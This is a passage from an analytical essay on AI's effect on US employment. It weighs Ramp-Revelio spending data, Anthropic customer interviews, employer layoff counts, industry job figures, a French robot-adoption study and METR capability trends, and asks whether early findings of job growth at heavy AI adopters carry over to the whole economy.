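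Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that contractors, especially those abroad, were among the first affected. A Chinese-language account by Huxiu (2026) adds that nine of the companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. This fits the fall in freelance spending that Stevens found in Ramp's records.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells Claude, and it interviewed its own customers, who had presumably found Claude useful enough to keep paying for it. A finding of few layoffs is convenient for a company whose products worry many workers. A finding that customers can grow without hiring is less comforting to workers, but it may appeal to other businesses thinking of buying Claude, so Anthropic's interest doesn't favor only one result.

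A bigger limitation is that the researchers, as Faisal notes, wanted a wide range of companies and did not try to make them representative. The interviews are good evidence that companies are using AI to avoid hiring, and they show how. But they can't establish that two thirds of American companies, or even of Anthropic's customers, are doing so.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Some companies blame AI for layoffs, and this has become much more common. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, according to CEO Magazyn Polska's *Zwolnienia związane z AI* (2026). In the same months of 2025, they blamed it for 54,694, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

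While cuts blamed on AI rose, total job cuts through November fell 41 percent from 2025, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. AI's share therefore rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent, and cuts that employers blamed on other causes fell by about half. Employers may now be blaming AI for cuts they would once have called restructuring. But that can't be the main reason other cuts fell, because more than half of the drop in the total came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025.

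The count also changes sharply from month to month. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, according to CME Group. In November they blamed it for 28 percent of 75,321 cuts, or about 21,000, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The total for August through October was under 9,000. A few large announcements probably account for much of the total, so it is hard to judge the trend from one month's figure.

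The number could overstate AI's role. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that it is based on employers' explanations, not on an independent measure of what caused each cut. An executive may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient than to admit that sales are weak or that the company hired too many people. A company might also lay people off to free up money for AI before the AI can do any of their work.

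Announced cuts may also be years away. In November, Procter & Gamble said it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. A company with that much time could make some of the cuts by not replacing people who leave, or could drop the plan.

But the count could also understate AI's role, because employers don't have to mention AI and the count excludes jobs that companies never fill. If the finance chiefs' forecast of about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026 is roughly right, the cuts that employers have blamed on AI make up less than a third of that reduction. Much of the rest could come from companies hiring fewer people.

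Early in 2026, Gallup asked laid-off workers why they had lost their jobs, and only 1 percent named AI or automation as the main cause, James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. They caution that others may have lost their jobs partly because of AI without being told. An employer may have cited "restructuring," for example, without explaining what prompted it.

Challenger's figure of 21 percent for AI's share of job cuts is compatible with Gallup's 1 percent because Challenger counts only announced cuts, which averaged about 63,000 a month in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March alone. Employers blamed AI for an average of about 13,000 announced cuts a month, or roughly 0.7 percent of the March total, which is close to Gallup's figure.

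Large technology companies can also lay off workers while small ones grow. The technology industry announced 178,450 job cuts through November, more than any other industry, while Kharazian and colleagues found their clearest growth at heavy adopters in the Information sector. A large software company may be cutting staff while startups that sell to the same customers are hiring.

### Managers' answers and payment records

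Managers can explain decisions that don't appear in the records, but they may be wrong about what would have happened without AI. Huxiu mentions a startup that said it would need four times as many staff without AI. Suppose it had 20 employees when it bought AI and now has 24. The Ramp-Revelio data would show growth of 20 percent. By the startup's own estimate, it would need 96 people without AI, so AI replaced 72 possible jobs.

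Both numbers could be accurate, but without AI the 72 jobs probably wouldn't have existed. At the heavy adopters' average salary, they would have cost about $9 million a year, and few startups of that size could have raised the money. The founder would more likely have attempted less work or never started the company. The number of people needed to do the same work without AI is therefore a poor estimate of how many the company would have employed.

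In the finance chiefs' survey, executives also believed AI was raising output per worker by more than their own answers about sales and staff implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the benefits may take time to appear in sales, or may be quality improvements that sales don't capture. But executives may also be overestimating how much AI helps them.

The researchers do have evidence that finance chiefs know their businesses well. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the executives' year-ahead forecasts of sales, prices and wages closely matched what happened at their companies. But estimating how much of a change in staffing is due to AI is a different task, and nobody can check those estimates against company accounts.

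With Ramp's payment records and Revelio's profiles, researchers can follow thousands of companies without relying on executives' opinions or memories. But with surveys, they can reach companies that use free AI tools or have never been Ramp customers, and can ask why they hired or didn't.

Ramp could combine the two by surveying companies in the month they start paying for AI, asking how many people they already planned to hire, whether they had just raised money and what they wanted the AI to do. If heavy adopters later hired more people than they had planned, while similar companies without AI kept to their plans, that would be much better evidence that AI had caused the growth. AI would be a poor explanation for hiring that companies had planned before they bought it.

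## Do the findings carry over to the whole economy and to newer AI?

Even if AI caused the whole 10.2 percent gap, it might not have added jobs to the economy. Heavy adopters may have taken customers from other companies, and they employ too few people to affect national totals much. Most of the AI they bought was far less capable than what companies can buy now. The biggest spenders now pay hundreds of times as much per employee, which could increase growth or reduce it.

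### When adopters take customers from rivals

Suppose companies A and B sell the same service to 100 customers each, with one employee per customer. A buys AI that lets it serve the same number of customers with 10 percent fewer staff. It cuts its price and gains 20 customers, 15 from B and 5 who had never bought the service. A now needs 108 employees for its 120 customers, and B needs 85 for its remaining 85. Together they employ 193 people, 7 fewer than before.

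If researchers compared A with B, AI would look very good for jobs. A grew by 8 percent and B shrank by 15 percent, so A is 27 percent ahead, and about two thirds of that gap comes from B's losses. The size of the error depends on how many customers each comparison company lost.

| Comparison companies | Change in A's staff | Change at each comparison company | Measured gap | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
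| One rival that loses 15 customers | +8% | −15% | 27% | −7 |
| Ten rivals that lose 15 customers between them | +8% | −1.5% | 9.6% | −7 |
| Companies in another market | +8% | 0% | 8% | −7 |

The last comparison measures A's growth correctly, but it still misses the seven lost jobs.

The Ramp-Revelio comparison is probably closer to the last two rows than to the first. Its comparison companies are small firms across the country that bought a lot of AI later, and most of them probably don't compete with a given adopter. For example, a startup that sells legal software rarely takes customers from one that makes video games. So the business that comparison companies lose to adopters probably inflates the 10.2 percent only a little. But a startup may well take customers from older, larger companies, and job losses there wouldn't affect the estimate.

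Comparing adopters with other companies could also miss jobs that AI creates elsewhere. If an adopter lowers its prices, its customers can spend the savings on other things, which may create jobs at companies that have never bought AI. If AI made every company more cautious about hiring, adopters and comparison companies would both hire less, and the comparison would miss the effect. In Denmark, only about a quarter of the relative job losses in AI-exposed industries came from adopters falling behind their peers, so this kind of comparison can miss most of the change in an industry's employment.

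### French manufacturers that bought robots

Companies that adopt a new technology can grow while their industry loses jobs. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots became more productive and employed more people. But they took business from competitors, whose costs had not fallen, and the overall effect on industry employment was negative.

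Robohub, a robotics news site, reports that from 2010 to 2015, hours worked rose by 10.9 percent at companies that adopted robots, and wages rose modestly. But a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in employment across the industry. Someone who studied only the adopters would have missed that fall and concluded that robots were good for factory jobs.

The 10.9 percent is close to the Ramp-Revelio figure only by coincidence. The French robot adopters were larger than their competitors, so they had more capacity to take business from them, while heavy AI adopters averaged 27 employees. Robots also reduced production workers' share of the French adopters' staff and the share of the value those firms produced that went to wages. Heavy AI adopters mostly kept the same mix of jobs, and the Ramp-Revelio report has no data on their output.

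The French study therefore shows that employment can grow by about 10 percent at adopters while falling across the industry, but not that this happened with AI. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to follow the adopters' competitors too. They could also compare whole industries or cities where AI spread at different speeds, which would include jobs lost at rivals. Acemoglu and colleagues mention earlier research that compared US local labor markets in this way for robots and found negative effects.

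### A gain of 4,500 jobs

The 10.2 percent gap amounts to about 4,500 extra jobs at the 1,664 heavy adopters, with an uncertainty range of about 2,400 to 6,700. The range for light adopters runs from about 28,000 fewer jobs to 20,000 more, a spread more than ten times as large as the 4,500-job gain at heavy adopters.

The companies that never adopted AI employed about 1.65 million people. If they lost 0.3 percent of their staff to competition from heavy adopters, the loss would cancel out the jobs the heavy adopters added. A loss that small would be very hard to detect in these data.

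These numbers are only an illustration, since the report's estimates apply to the average firm, not the average worker. The true gain would be below 4,500 jobs if the smallest heavy adopters grew fastest in percentage terms, and above 4,500 if the largest did.

Revelio estimates US nonfarm employment at about 158.8 million, according to EconoTimes' *Revelio Labs Estimates U.S. Nonfarm Employment Rose by 37,600 Jobs in November* (2026). A gain of 4,500 jobs is about one in every 35,000. The sample covers only some of the companies that use AI heavily, so the national effect could be many times larger. But the report found a statistically significant gain only in the Information sector, which employs 1.7 percent of US workers. Even if every employer in that sector grew by the estimated 13.4 percent, with no losses elsewhere, the gain would be about 370,000 jobs, or 0.2 percent of the national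 total.

### US employment up to November 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labor force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* implies that employment grew only about 0.6 percent over that year, though the 885,000 figure appears to predate revisions that removed 78,000 jobs from September and October.

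Economists disagreed about whether November was a bad month. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought that employers couldn't add many jobs because almost everyone who wanted work had it. The labor force had shrunk by 1 million in a year, which supports this view. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and described a market with little hiring and few layoffs. Wages grew by only 3 percent over the year, less than inflation, which suggests that employers weren't competing for scarce workers. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas thought productivity was replacing job growth as the source of economic growth. A growing effect of AI could explain that, but so could other causes of higher productivity.

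We can't tell from these totals whether AI is adding or removing jobs. Finance chiefs expected AI to reduce employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or about 42,000 a month. The Bureau's revision for September alone was larger, cutting the estimated gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000, as Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows. A loss as large as the finance chiefs expected could therefore go unnoticed in the monthly figures.

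Comparing industries is a little more informative. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), which analyzes data for insurers that cover workplace injuries, compared job growth in early 2026 with the Census Bureau's figures for AI use. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Adoption Shows Early Negative Correlation With Job Growth* (2026), industries that used more AI tended to be losing jobs, while those that used less were adding them. Health care and professional services were exceptions, since they used a lot of AI and still did well. NCCI suggests that jobs there involve many different tasks, so AI can take over one and leave people more time for the rest.

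The next table updates the comparison to November, using employment figures from Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). The adoption rates are for companies in the Ramp-Revelio sample in December 2025. The industry definitions don't match exactly. For example, the employment figure for "financial activities" includes real estate, but the adoption rate doesn't.

| Industry | AI adopters in sample | Jobs, November 2026 | Change over 12 months |
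|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 54% | 2.74 million | −109,000 (−3.8%) |
| Financial activities | 44% | 9.08 million | −103,000 (−1.1%) |
| Professional and business services | 36% | 22.59 million | +197,000 (+0.9%) |
| Manufacturing | 23% | 12.7 million | +104,000 (+0.8%) |
| Construction | 15% | 8.37 million | +93,000 (+1.1%) |
| Health care and social assistance | 14% | 24.0 million | +470,500 (+2.0%) |
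| Leisure and hospitality | 11 to 12% | 16.9 million | −14,000 (−0.1%) |

The two industries with the highest adoption rates lost the most jobs, but seven industries are too few to support a conclusion about AI, and other factors affected both. Employment at mortgage lenders and brokers began collapsing in 2022, well before most companies used AI. The Information sector, which includes film studios, broadcasters and phone companies as well as software publishers, hired too many people during the pandemic. Wolf Street blames AI for the sector's later decline but offers no evidence. It also says many of these workers moved to similar jobs at workplaces the Bureau classifies under other industries.

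Health care's rank in AI use also depends on the data. NCCI treats it as an industry with high AI use, but it is near the bottom in the Ramp-Revelio sample. If the Ramp-Revelio ranking is right, health care isn't an exception.

AI is also creating jobs at companies that build the infrastructure for it. Wolf Street attributes some of the growth in manufacturing and construction to data centers and the equipment that fills them. These jobs don't depend on whether companies that use AI hire more people as a result, and some of them will end when construction slows.

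The report found clear growth at heavy adopters only in the Information sector, which lost 109,000 jobs overall in a year. The sample's heavy adopters employed 44,000 people across all sectors before adoption, so those in Information can have added at most about 6,000 jobs, which is compatible with the sector's much larger loss. Startups could have grown by taking customers from large software companies, or the large companies could have been cutting staff for unrelated reasons, and the industry totals fit both explanations.

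In October, the broadest recent study, by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, although the Stanford payroll study shows young workers losing ground in occupations exposed to AI.

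The Yale result is good evidence against job losses on the scale that some AI executives had predicted, but weaker evidence about competition between companies. If an accounting firm with AI takes clients from one without it, and hires some of the accountants its rival lays off, the mix of occupations hardly changes. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the research on labor demand as inconclusive. Most of that research compares occupations or industries by their AI exposure, and the differences it finds could easily have other causes.

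### Old AI and small bills

The Ramp-Revelio data end in February 2026, and the companies in the 24-month estimate had all adopted AI by late 2023. The average heavy adopter in the sample adopted AI around January 2025. At that point, few companies were yet using capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. This was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported up to 27 hours for public models, on harder tasks with answers that can be checked. The length was doubling about every 3.6 months, so at that rate it would have grown more than fivefold between the end of the Ramp and Revelio report's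 data and November.

Another METR study, summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That slower period covers much of the time when the report's companies were adopting AI.

Spending has changed even more. Heavy adopters paid an average of about $34 per employee per month in their first three months. In June 2026, the top 1 percent of companies in Ramp's data paid $7,500, more than 200 times as much (Dina, 2026, *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*). The table also includes July figures from *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) and October figures from a Chinese-language article, *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (方, 2026).

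| AI spending per employee per month | Top 1% | Top 10% | Typical company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in June 2026 | $7,500 | $611 | $11 |
| July 2026 | $7,400 | about $650 | about $12 |
| October 2026 | $10,199 | about $801 | $16 |

The comparison with heavy adopters is imperfect because the report's heavy group is much wider than the top 1 percent, and its figure covers only the first months of use, before spending tends to rise. But the contrast is too large for these differences to explain. A company that spends $34 per employee today spends only about twice as much as the typical company and far less than companies in the top tenth.

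A dollar also buys more AI than it used to. By June, the price of tokens from a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, had fallen 98 percent since late 2022, according to 虎嗅网's *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026). Companies' total AI bills still rose, because agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

Spending growth may be slowing, though. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), Ramp's economist reports that AI spending reached a new peak in October but rose only 1.65 percent from September. He had already written about signs that the rapid growth investors assumed was starting to break down.

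The report therefore can't show what happens at a company that spends thousands of dollars per employee. Extending its pattern from $34 a month to $7,500 would be a guess, even if AI caused the gain.

### Why newer AI might add more jobs

If heavy adopters grew because software became cheaper, better coding agents should lead to more growth. More capable AI could also help people start companies that would otherwise need too much money.

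Newer AI might also bring growth to more industries. Kharazian and colleagues argue that developers need to build tools for companies whose work isn't organized around code and whose staff are less technical. With such tools, a construction company or a clinic might benefit as software startups seem to have.

Companies would also still need people for work that AI does badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. A company that can write software ten times faster still has to decide what to build and persuade customers to buy it, and it may need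 more people for that.

Ramp has some evidence that people still direct most of the work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' use of AI tokens stays steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, just as their card spending does. If agents were working around the clock without direction, use should be more even and weekend use should be rising, but neither is happening. This evidence shows who starts the work, not how many people a company needs. Token use would follow the same pattern if two engineers with agents did the work of ten and worked only on weekdays.

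### Why newer AI might reverse the growth

An AI model that can finish a day's work by itself is a closer substitute for an employee than one that helps with an email. In the Stanford payroll study, employment fell for young workers mainly in occupations where people handed whole tasks to AI, and the number of such occupations could grow as models become able to complete longer tasks.

Lower costs can also stop helping employment if AI takes over enough of the work. In the earlier example of a company that passes its savings on to customers, with a demand elasticity of 2, employment rose by 13 percent when AI saved 20 percent of the labor. With the same elasticity, it would rise by 54 percent if AI saved 80 percent of the labor, but fall by 13 percent if AI saved 95 percent. For the last result, the company would have to sell 17 times as much as before. Few markets could absorb that, so in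 practice employment would probably start to fall much sooner.

At current prices, the heaviest users may also have to choose between more AI and more engineers, a choice the report's companies did not face. At the top 1 percent's October rate, a 27-person company would pay $3.3 million a year for AI, almost as much as its salary bill at the heavy adopters' average pay. But some of the heaviest users sell products that run on AI, so their AI bills rise as they gain customers, and they may be hiring to serve those customers.

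The early adopters' advantage may also fade as their rivals buy AI, and companies that adopt later may gain less because they are mostly catching up. This could shrink the gap even if AI keeps getting better.

Which side is right depends mainly on how much more customers will buy as prices fall and how long AI stays weak at judgment. The Ramp-Revelio report has no data on either. Two full years of data on companies that adopt AI in late 2026 won't exist until late 2028. If METR's trend continued until then, AI could complete tasks about 100 times as long as it can today.
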